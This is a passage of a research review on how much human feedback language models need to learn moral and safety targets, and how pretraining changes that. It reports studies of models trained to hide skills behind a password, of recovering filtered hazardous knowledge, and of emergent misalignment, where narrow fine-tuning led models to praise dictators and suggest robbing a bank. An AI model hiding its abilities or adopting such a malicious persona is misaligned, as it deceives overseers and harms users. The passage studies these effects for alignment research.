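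The test used 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". For all four base models, the self-made labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time. Fine-tuning on the self-made labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels, and slightly better for three of the four models. On everyday morality in ETHICS, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 65% to 86%. This is strong evidence for selection, because nobody gave the models any correct moral answers. It may also help explain why Song and colleagues' ethics scores stayed flat between one and 1,000 demonstrations.

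Human labels still seem to help with the rest. Delphi scored 98.0% on Norm Bank's yes-or-no claims after training on the full set, far above 81%. Some of that advantage may come from learning patterns left by the program that reversed the statements, since these would appear in both the training and test claims.

The method was weakest on the well-being part of ETHICS, where Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 52% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people. But most of these questions are about which of two experiences is more pleasant, and Jiang and colleagues' older T5 model scored 82.8% on them after 100 human labels. The two studies used different samples of questions, but the gap is large. The models may have been able to learn the concept easily even though they didn't use it by default. Alizadeh and colleagues acknowledge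 that the method seems to work only when a concept is already salient to the model.

A model also cannot infer from coherence which moral standard its developer wants. A strict rule against lying and a rule that allows kind lies can each produce a consistent set of verdicts. The method would tend to find whichever set the model predicts more easily, and a developer who wanted the other would still need labels on the cases where the two sets differ.

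*MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied the easier task of recognising which moral concerns a text raises, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Asking GPT-4o-mini about all five at once worked much better than asking about each separately. On Reddit comments, its score for recognising authority roughly doubled, from 0.21 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding definitions or labelled examples to the prompt brought no significant gain. The prompt also beat models fine-tuned on human labels when the texts came from a new source, but the best fine-tuned model did better on the kinds of text it was trained on. Labels therefore helped most in teaching what was specific to a particular set of texts and raters.

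### The weight given to each consideration

A model may recognise every consideration in a dilemma and still weigh them differently from people. The Moral Machine experiment collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave similar dilemmas to 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters. For each one, he estimated how much nine factors affected its choices, including age, the number of lives and whether a pedestrian was crossing legally. He then measured the distance D between these nine numbers and the human averages:

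D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where S is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger is about 21% closer to the human averages, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounts for half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering came closer still, especially the smaller ones.

Takemoto did not fine-tune the models on these dilemmas, but most had already been trained to follow instructions, so the trend does not isolate the effect of pretraining. The target is also an average over people in 233 countries and territories, and may not match the priorities of any one of them.

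Labels can change such weights much faster than size does. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) fine-tuned language models on 3,960 human decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. The models then predicted people's choices much better. Before fine-tuning, they favoured the lighter drinker less often than people did, and fine-tuning brought them close to the human rate. They also learned to express indecision, which they had never done before.

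The fine-tuned models still missed some of the finer patterns in people's choices. The number of labels may not be the reason. The decisions came from many people, so a pattern in the pooled data could reflect several groups with different priorities. A model would need to represent more than one set of priorities to fit it.

### Written principles in place of labels

A developer can also write down a moral standard and have a language model apply it. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own replies. A model then uses the same principles to compare pairs of replies, and its choices replace human comparisons about harmlessness. Anthropic's researchers still used human comparisons to teach helpfulness.

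OpenAI's rule-based rewards divide a policy into small statements that a language model can check, such as whether a reply contains an apology or judges the user. The checks combine into a score used in training. People write the rules and label a small set of replies to tune the checks, while the model still learns general helpfulness from human comparisons. Both methods reduce the number of labels needed to teach the written standard, but not the number needed for everything else a chatbot must learn.

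Google's experiment shows that a written policy can leave much unsettled. Krause and Chang report that the first model missed many violations even though it had a description of the banned content. The experts supplied about 650 labels for the easier policy and 400 for the harder one, including the labels set aside for testing. These labels were for borderline ads, where the policy's wording helped least.

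Moral principles leave similar gaps because they conflict. Jiang and colleagues give the example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting people. They added ten written principles, such as "do not kill", to a version of Delphi. The combined system breaks a situation into parts, collects verdicts on each from Delphi and from the rules, and looks for the most consistent overall answer. The rules can correct Delphi's verdict on cases like "mass genocide for greater good", which humans rarely get wrong. But for ordinary situations the system still relied on Delphi's training set.

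The text of a principle is also a poor guide to how training on it will change a model's behaviour. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, started with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 49 of these, they could find 4,000 suitable comparisons in public datasets, some labelled by people and some by AI. They trained a separate copy of each of four base models on each value, then tested how this changed behaviour on all the other values.

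In the tests, a model had to choose between two actions, each supported by a different value. Suppose a model follows honesty in 60% of such conflicts, and in 80% after training on humility. The training has closed half of the gap to 100%, so it scores 0.5. Liu and colleagues calculated this score for each pair of values, then tried to predict which values would affect each other most.

Similarity between the written descriptions barely predicted the results, with a correlation of 0.05. Patterns in the base model's internal activity as it applied each value predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.45, though still below the best possible score for such a method, about 0.89. Different base models also had similar patterns of similarity between values, with an average correlation of 0.84. Pretraining therefore seems to group values in ways that their descriptions do not show. Labels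 for one value can partly teach another, or work against it, so adding up the labels needed for each principle does not give the number needed for a whole constitution.

Liu and colleagues used the same number of comparisons for every value, so their results do not show which values need more. They left out 17 of the 66 values because the public datasets contained too few relevant comparisons. For values that rarely come up in ordinary conversation, finding suitable cases to label may take the most effort.

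### Disagreement that comes from different values

Raters may disagree because one of them made a mistake, a question was unclear, or they hold different values. More raters or a better question can help in the first two cases. In the third, a majority vote discards the minority's view before training begins.

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, keep the individual labels and group them by the reasons raters gave, by a standard list of human values, or by the raters' backgrounds. The model learns a separate adjustment for each group, and training also pushes its average prediction for a group towards that group's actual answers. They found that this method predicted labels better than existing methods and preserved more of the minority views.

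Part of this advantage comes from extra information. When the method groups labels by the raters' reasons, it also uses the reason behind each test label to choose the group. A rater who has just written about protecting a patient's privacy has largely revealed how they would decide the nurse's case. A chatbot asked for advice usually has no such statement, so it must ask about the user's values or infer them some other way.

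Grouping also leaves fewer labels for each group. If 10,000 labels come equally from ten groups with nothing in common, each group's standard must be learned from only 1,000 labels. In practice, groups share a great deal, so Parappan and Henao use a common model with a small adjustment for each group. A minority that supplies 2% of the labels would still contribute only 200, so a developer who wants to represent it well may have to recruit more of its members.

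### One person's values

Suppose 70% of people think a nurse should keep a secret, and opinion splits 70–30 on every other contested question too. A model that gives everyone the same answer can agree with a randomly chosen person at most 70% of the time, by giving the majority's answer, however many labels it has. A model of one person could agree with that person almost always, limited only by how consistently they answer. Modelling one person instead of everyone therefore raises the maximum possible agreement, but labels from other people become less useful.

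The number of labels needed depends on how much of their moral standards people share. Suppose a person's standard takes 25 bits to describe given the model, with 20 bits the same for everyone and 5 personal. Learning the standards of 1,000 people separately would take at least 25,000 perfectly chosen yes-or-no labels. Learning the shared part only once would reduce the minimum to 5,020, or about five per person. If pretraining had already supplied the shared part, the labels would only need to convey the personal part.

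*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) replaces personal labels with a questionnaire. People read 57 short descriptions of a person and rate how similar that person is to them on a six-point scale. Their answers produce a score for each of 19 values, such as security or achievement. When a user asks for advice, a language model rates each value's relevance to the question from 0 to 1 and multiplies this by the user's score. The chatbot receives only the two values with the highest results and a note of relevant values that the user considers unimportant.

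They tested this on 152 profiles, chosen from a survey of 959 Americans to be as different as possible. Naming the two relevant values worked better than giving the model the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity. It also worked better than giving it the full profile, so the model benefited from help in choosing what mattered. The best results came from combining the prompt with small adapters, one trained for each value. Because the adapters aren't trained for individual people, a new user only needs to fill in the questionnaire.

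The 57 answers carry at most 147 bits, and much less in practice because several questions measure the same value. Identifying which of 152 known profiles a person has would take only eight ideal yes-or-no labels if the person were perfectly consistent, and at least 27 if they gave the wrong answer 20% of the time. But real people do not fit exactly into 152 profiles, and two people with the same profile may still disagree about the nurse.

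Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured which values the replies expressed and did not try to predict each person's decisions. Testing such predictions would also require labels from each person. A developer might need one person's decisions on about 100 new cases to estimate a model's agreement with that person to within ten percentage points. Checking a personal model could therefore take more of its user's time than the questionnaire used to set it up.

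## Experiments that change what pretraining contained

Researchers often credit pretraining when a model needs few labels, but most of them could not control what their models had read. A more direct test is to change the pretraining text, give the resulting models the same feedback, and compare labels to target. If feedback selects a concept that pretraining supplied, labels to target should rise when researchers remove the concept from the pretraining text and fall when they add it. If feedback itself teaches the concept, the number should stay about the same whatever the model read earlier.

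Learning theory can be used to estimate roughly how large a change to expect. In the earlier example with 5% error, each halving of a concept's prior weight raised the number of labels needed by about 14. Removing text that had made a concept a thousand times more probable would therefore add about 140 labels. An experiment that tests a model only after 1,000 and 2,000 labels could easily miss that difference. Removing the concept completely could make the target impossible to learn.

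The ideal experiment would pretrain two models on text that differs in a single concept, then train both on increasing numbers of labels. Because pretraining is expensive, most researchers keep the later training fixed and compare final scores. This shows whether the pretraining text mattered, but only indirectly how much it reduced the number of labels needed.

### Pretraining measured as extra data

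Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, made an early measurement of this kind at OpenAI. They trained models to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. They then asked how much additional Python a from-scratch model would need in order to predict code as well as a pretrained model of the same size. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it followed a simple formula when Python was scarce:

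D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters. For models pretrained on English, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^0.18 is about 9.7 and N^0.38 is about 770, so the formula gives a D_T of about 140 million characters. A model trained from scratch would therefore need nearly 500 times as much Python to do as well. Hernandez and colleagues got about 1,000 times from their measured curves for the same case, so the formula is off by a factor of about two here.

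They also changed the pretraining text to half English and half code in languages other than Python. This raised k to 210,000 and lowered α to 0.096. With the same 300,000 characters of Python, D_T becomes about 550 million, almost four times as much as before. If the formula held for amounts of Python far below those it was fitted to, this model would need practically no Python to match the English-only model given 300,000 characters. For the English-trained models, increasing the number of parameters tenfold helped about as much as increasing the amount of Python a hundredfold.

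Pretraining could also do harm. When Python data was plentiful, it left the smallest models performing worse than those trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, meaning that the pretrained weights no longer adapted well.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) prefers a formula that takes in the amount of pretraining directly:

loss = (G + A/p^a) / f^b + E

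Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants. As p grows, A/p^a shrinks towards zero but G remains, and only fine-tuning data can reduce the effect of G. Under this formula, more pretraining lowers the amount of fine-tuning data needed for a given loss, but never to zero.

This fits the prediction that relevant pretraining reduces the data needed later. However, Hernandez and colleagues' models learned from ordinary code rather than human judgements, and the team cautioned that the pattern might not carry over to supervised or reinforcement learning.

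### Fine-tuning a model at different stages of pretraining

Some developers publish copies of a model saved during pretraining, called checkpoints. Fine-tuning each checkpoint on the same data shows what additional pretraining contributes. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that later checkpoints of a RoBERTa model needed fewer adjustable parameters for fine-tuning.

Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro and Char*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo 1B separately on four tasks, including summarising news and judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 6,000 examples for each task. People had written or labelled the answers. They also fine-tuned each checkpoint on a general collection of instructions, then tested it on several sets of questions.

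On some tests, such as the commonsense test HellaSwag, the model improved during pretraining and fine-tuning added nothing at any checkpoint. On others, such as the sentence task, its score stayed flat throughout pretraining but rose sharply after fine-tuning. Later checkpoints scored higher on the sentence task after fine-tuning than earlier ones did, so pretraining had evidently been adding something useful that the test could not detect before fine-tuning.

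This supports a mix of the two readings. The examples drew on something built up during pretraining, yet even early checkpoints gained a lot from them. The contrast between the two groups is less reliable, because the model was fine-tuned on examples of the sentence task before being tested on it, but only on the general instructions before being tested on HellaSwag. Sun and Dredze kept the number of examples at 6,000 and did not train on comparisons, so their curves do not show how many labels each stage of pretraining saves.

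### Whether more fine-tuning can make up for less pretraining

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained four eight-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. They trained the first only on general text, which included some maths and code. For the other three, a fifth of the text was worked answers to questions in maths, science and code. The team then fine-tuned all four on the same kind of high-quality demonstrations, written by strong language models, but gave the first model twice as many.

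| Reasoning data in pretraining | Fine-tuning data | Maths | Science | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Double | 48.1% | 40.7% | 14.6% | 32.7% |
| Small, high-quality set | Standard | 50.5% | 40.0% | 24.8% | 34.1% |
| Large, varied set | Standard | 60.8% | 50.7% | 28.6% | 46.8% |
| Both sets | Standard | 64.7% | 53.7% | 35.6% | 49.8% |

Even with twice the demonstrations, the first model averaged 34.0%, while the others averaged from 37.3% to 51.0%. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers did not close the gap. Afterwards, the first model averaged 37.9% and the strongest model averaged 56.7%.

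The results of Akter and colleagues suggest that the model without reasoning data would need more than twice as many demonstrations to catch up, and perhaps many times more. They don't establish the paper's stronger conclusion, that fine-tuning cannot compensate for a weak foundation. Doubling the demonstrations brought this model level with the weakest of the others in science and within three points of it in maths. In the earlier fine-tuning experiments, ten more points could take three or four times as many demonstrations, so a single doubling is little evidence of what ten times as many would do. The fine-tuning demonstrations also came from the small high-quality set, which two of the other models had already studied in pretraining.

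Feedback may also fail without some minimum of relevant pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial reasoning problems so that the researchers knew exactly what each model had been trained on. Reinforcement learning could carry a skill over to a new kind of context only if pretraining had included some of that context, though a small amount was enough. Li and Liu's analysis of zero-probability answers would predict this result.

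### Hidden skills and missing knowledge

A low count is easier to interpret when the skill is known to be present. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created such cases in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training capable models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models seemed to lack the skill.

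For tasks with long answers, such as coding and maths, fine-tuning on a single demonstration written by GPT-4 often restored most of the hidden skill. For multiple-choice questions, restoring it took a few hundred correct answers from an answer key. One likely reason is that a choice among four answers carries at most two bits of information. In a separate test, small models trained to hide the skill from the start needed two to four times as much data as those trained to hide it later.

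Restoring missing knowledge takes much longer. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered out text related to hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8 to 9% of the documents. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on biology papers. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than 400 times as much text as LIMA's entire training set. Earlier researchers had left such knowledge in the model and trained the model not to use it, and further training undid that suppression within several hundred steps or fewer.

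O'Brien and colleagues separated the two cases even more clearly by fine-tuning both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the removed subject. The suppressed knowledge soon returned, but the filtered models' scores did not change. The articles could not have taught the missing biology, so the models with suppressed knowledge must have had it all along. The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the facts, which shows that they had kept the ability to read and use such information.

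*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared the cases on one scale. The researchers removed medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version they dropped whole documents, and in another they blanked out only the medical words and phrases. They also applied unlearning, further training meant to erase a subject, to a normally pretrained model.

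The researchers then trained every model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. At the largest size, the model that had never seen medical words needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model. The model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many as the unlearned model, perhaps because scattered medical phrases had survived in other documents. The unlearned model recovered fastest even though it had started out much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, so a poor score before training was a bad guide to how much a model had to learn.

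For factual knowledge, these results match the prediction well. But the later training used documents rather than labels, and the researchers measured it in tokens, so the ratio of 300 million tokens of biology to one demonstration of coding is not a valid measure of how much more teaching biology requires. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that, in an artificial medical world, models pretrained only on safe text could still combine what they had learned into unsafe answers. Removing the text about a behaviour therefore does not guarantee that the behaviour is absent.

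### Removing a subject can make a rule about it easier to teach

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model has to learn about a subject before it can learn how to respond to questions about it. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary requests, using the same examples for each model. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify which replies were refusals.

If the selection reading is right, the models that had never learned medicine should have been harder to train to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones. The model pretrained without medical documents was, and it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. But the model pretrained without medical words refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests.

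Their explanation is that medicine as a whole stood out because it was unfamiliar, so the model only had to separate words it had been trained on from words it had not. Rathi and Radford also tested how well simple classifiers could tell neurology from infectious disease using the models' internal activity, and those built on filtered models struggled with this finer distinction. Removing a subject from pretraining can thus reduce the feedback needed to teach a blunt rule about it while increasing the feedback needed to teach a subtle one.

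Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained versions of OLMo 1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0 and 25% of the total. Models trained on more of it produced more toxic text and were also better at recognising toxicity in text that people had labelled.

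The researchers then steered each model away from toxicity by shifting its internal activity as it generated text. Up to a point, models trained on more toxic text became less toxic after steering than those trained on less. A small artificial experiment suggested that this happens because a network tends to store a concept that is rare in the training text in a direction that overlaps with other concepts, so pushing against it disturbs them too. With more examples, the concept's direction becomes more distinct.

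This is good evidence that a concept can become easier to control when pretraining contains more of it, even if the pretraining examples show the opposite of the desired behaviour. However, Li and colleagues did not vary the number of labels, so we can only infer that fewer would be needed.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the target is knowledge or a tendency. Facts come from a small set of documents, and filtering can remove them. Tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge, so a model can learn them from many kinds of text. It may also need to understand such a tendency in order to avoid it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results, and moral judgement seems closer to a tendency than to a fact.

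### Adding examples of good behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text about AI in the pretraining data of four models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used language models to write millions of articles, stories and textbook chapters in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one set and badly in the other, and each set made up about 1% of one model's pretraining text. The third model was trained on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and the fourth on ordinary text.

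Each test question described a scenario and offered two actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to its developers' specification or to its own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in one set of questions but not those in the other.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios covered | Bad choices, scenarios not covered |
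|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 machine-made comparisons. About 176,000 of these examples concerned safety. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI.

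The models therefore ended at very different levels after the same feedback, and 176,000 safety examples did not bring the ordinary model to the level the other had reached before post-training began. That suggests a large saving in labels, but there are two reasons for caution. Most of the safety examples dealt with misuse and toxic language rather than an AI seeking power or deceiving people, so feedback on those last two subjects might have closed the gap much faster. The saving also required roughly 7.5 million extra documents, about 40 for every safety example. Machines wrote these documents, so they took little human effort, but they still amount to a great deal of teaching.

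More surprisingly, the model pretrained on documents about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices after post-training than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training could target the bad behaviour more easily because pretraining had made it distinct, much as with the 4chan text. The documents seem to have taught the model a concept of bad behaviour, and the feedback then determined whether the model acted on it or avoided it.

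*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) added a wider range of material to the pretraining of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Language models rewrote some harmful web pages as explanations of the harm, turned others into conversations in which someone politely refuses a request, and wrote short pieces of moral education. The team also marked harmful passages with a special tag. The safety labels that guided this work came from language models. Together, these changes cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%.

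The package contained so many changes that this result alone does not show what the moral education contributed. It is also unclear whether the protection lasts, because when O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on several of these models, a filtered version did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than an unfiltered one. The timing of such changes can matter as well as their content. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) applied the same kinds of change at different times. Starting partway through pretraining gave the safest ordinary answers, while starting at the beginning gave the best results with a method that steers the model as it writes.

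### Targets that nobody has tested this way

These experiments cover programming, reasoning, factual knowledge, refusals, toxic language and an AI's choices in risky situations. Only those on Python, biology and medicine varied the amount of later training over a wide range to see how much a model needed, and none of those used labels. The closest test with human comparisons is still the one that added a stage of training on forum votes, which made a small set of later labels more effective.

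The list doesn't include style, which would be awkward to test because all text has some style, and removing every cheerful passage from a trillion tokens would remove much else. It doesn't include truthfulness either. Filtering out facts changes what a model knows but doesn't change whether it admits when it doesn't know something.

Experiments that change pretraining have come closer to testing moral judgement. The moral education texts were meant to teach it, but the main test was whether attacks succeeded. Tice and colleagues' scenarios have a right answer that most people would accept, unlike the case of the nurse and the dying patient's secret. Hendrycks and colleagues used the same moral labels for BERT and RoBERTa, which had different pretraining, but nobody had varied how much of the pretraining text was about morality.

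The amount of computing required explains part of the gap. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. But they got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last tenth of pretraining. A team could study moral judgement the same way by adding moral argument to the last tenth of one run and neutral text to the last tenth of another, then training both models on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 human comparisons of answers to dilemmas.

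## Broad effects of small datasets and evidence from model internals

Researchers can also study existing models to learn about what pretraining supplied. They can fine-tune a model on data too narrow to describe all of the resulting behaviour, so that the rest must come from the model, or compare a model's internal activity before and after feedback.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In the best-known narrow fine-tuning experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on 6,000 machine-written demonstrations in which a user asks for help with Python and the assistant supplies code with security flaws. The fine-tuned models then began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

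How common emergent misalignment appears to be depends on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a preregistered set of 48.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. When the requests presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the misalignment largely disappeared. Since the code barely differed, the models seem to have learned from what it implied about its author. But the educational framing may not prevent misalignment in every model. In Nadaf's runs on Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and code framed as educational did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time.

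Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), an OpenAI team separate from the two earlier Wang teams, found the same effect in other subject areas in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers from any one area made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit cash. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

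Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can make a model misaligned while leaving it coherent. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen 32B models trained on narrow text datasets gave misaligned answers 18 to 39% of the time and incoherent ones less than 1% of the time. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time.

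The fine-tuning does more than undo safety training. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the demonstrations with reinforcement learning, using a language model to grade the answers of OpenAI's o3-mini and reward inaccurate ones. This too produced broad misalignment. Since a reward conveys far less information than a demonstration, they infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. But a full training run includes many rewards, so the result does not show how few bits of feedback are enough.

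### Reversing the change with good examples

Wang and colleagues then took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on secure ones. After 35 training steps with four demonstrations each, the misalignment rate was 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. The paper gives the number of demonstrations as 120 in one place and 200 in another, though 35 steps of four would make 140. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the misalignment rate to 0.5%.

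So few demonstrations could hardly have taught a model from scratch how to behave towards people, and the health advice was unrelated to the subject of the original training. The model must have kept its earlier behaviour in a form that was easy to restore. It recovered less completely from its original habit of writing insecure code. After retraining on health advice, it still wrote insecure code more often than the model retrained on secure code. In a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their earlier rates after 180 steps.

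The 6,000 examples used to misalign the model were the whole dataset and may be more than was needed, so that number can't be compared directly with the roughly 140 examples that realigned it. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000, health advice caused misalignment only when at least a quarter of the answers were bad, and code only when at least three quarters were. Those thresholds don't give the minimum number of bad answers either, because the good answers in each mixture counteracted the bad ones.

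### Old names for birds

Small datasets can have broad effects even when their content is harmless. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions asking for the name of a bird, with 208 outdated American bird names as the answers. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a broad 19th-century persona. For instance, the fine-tuned model would give the number of US states as 38.

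The names came from a book published in 1838, but the country had 38 states only from 1876 to 1889. The examples had taught the model to answer as if it were in the 19th century, but not in which year, and the model filled in the rest from its pretraining data. A developer who wanted it to answer as if it were exactly 1838 would need more or better examples.

Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect in open-weight models, but Clarke and colleagues found a way to strengthen it. They put the name Michael in front of each request that received an old bird name, and trained Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B on 600 such examples. A language model judged at most 10% of the answers to later questions from "Michael" to be in a 19th-century style. When they added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice asked the same questions and received names still in use, the share rose to 71.9% for Qwen and 77.3%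 for Gemma. It stayed low when the question came from anyone else.

The 600 old names were the same in both cases. Clarke and colleagues suggest that without a contrast, a model can associate the old-fashioned answers with questions about birds. The modern answers rule that out, leaving Michael as the explanation. The number of old names also mattered, since Gemma's rate was 7.7% with only 100 of them in a training set of the same total size. How strongly a model learns a behaviour therefore depends on both the number of examples that show it and the rest of the training data.

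### Why a broad change may be easier to learn

A rule that makes a model malicious in general can have a shorter description than one that makes it give only bad medical advice, even though the narrow rule might seem simpler to learn. Suppose a model needs three bits to pick out "gives reckless advice", because pretraining made that kind of character familiar, and seven more to add "but only about medicine". Under the Occam bound, the broad rule then starts with 128 times the weight of the narrow one. Every example of bad medical advice fits both rules, so even 6,000 of them leave the ratio unchanged, and only examples on other subjects can distinguish the two.

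By the same reasoning, bad advice on several subjects should have broader effects than the same amount on one, because it rules out the narrow explanations. Nadaf found this when he divided a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects.

A narrow solution seems hard to find with ordinary training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset. It found no strong run that stayed better aligned on other questions while fitting the training data equally well.

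Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how often fine-tuned models showed a trained trait inside and outside the subject of the training data. Across many training settings, the relationship between the two rates followed nearly the same curve for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Lowering the learning rate or training for less time reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned within the original subject. For unsafe behaviour, training only the later layers worked better, because the model still learned the narrow behaviour well but showed it less elsewhere. How broadly a trait spreads therefore depends partly on which weights the training can change, not only on which rule is simpler to describe.

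### The persona selection account

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains such results by proposing that training on an answer makes the Assistant, the persona that post-training refines, more like the sort of character who would give that answer. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, and someone who uses obsolete bird names is more likely to be living in the 19th century.

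The account also explains why changing the prompt can undo the effect. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, providing it is no longer a sign of malice, and models trained on such examples do not become broadly misaligned. The same answers can teach two different targets, depending on what they imply about the Assistant in light of the request.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. They leave open whether a model might have a source of goal-directed behaviour outside any persona. They also acknowledge that post-training creates some new internal representations, and that representations reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret. If so, researchers would mostly find the reused ones and overestimate how common they are.

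The account does not easily explain some mistakes. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and one answered "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, then contradicted itself. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author who cannot write a character well. That may be right, but it makes the account hard to refute, since almost any behaviour unlike a person's could count as bad writing. The account also does not predict how many examples it should take to change a persona.

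*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) adds that how far a behaviour spreads depends on which persona the training context evokes and how that persona relates to the default one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its personas distinct. It suggests testing this by training a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires in different personas. If the Assistant still became more harmful, the damage would not be necessary for that change.

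### How to tell whether a direction came before feedback

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called activations, with 5,120 numbers per token in Qwen2.5 14B. A direction is a pattern of change across the list. If the activations move one way along a direction for friendly text and the opposite way for hostile text, the direction represents that difference.

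The simplest way to look for one is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. It gives each number a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(toxic) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The weights w define the direction. To test whether the model uses this direction, researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations as it writes. They can also block the direction by removing the component along w from the activations.

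| Test | What a positive result shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the model after feedback | The trained model can tell the two kinds of text apart | Whether it could do so before |
| Probe the model before feedback | The distinction was already there | Whether the model uses it |
| Steer the model before feedback | The direction already affected behaviour | Whether feedback works through it |
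| Block the direction during training | The training depends on it | Whether the block also damaged other abilities |

Researchers should repeat the steering and blocking tests with random directions, because any large enough disturbance will change what a model writes.

### Personas inside the model

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, in this case 2.1 million. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, then steered the model with the 1,000 most promising.

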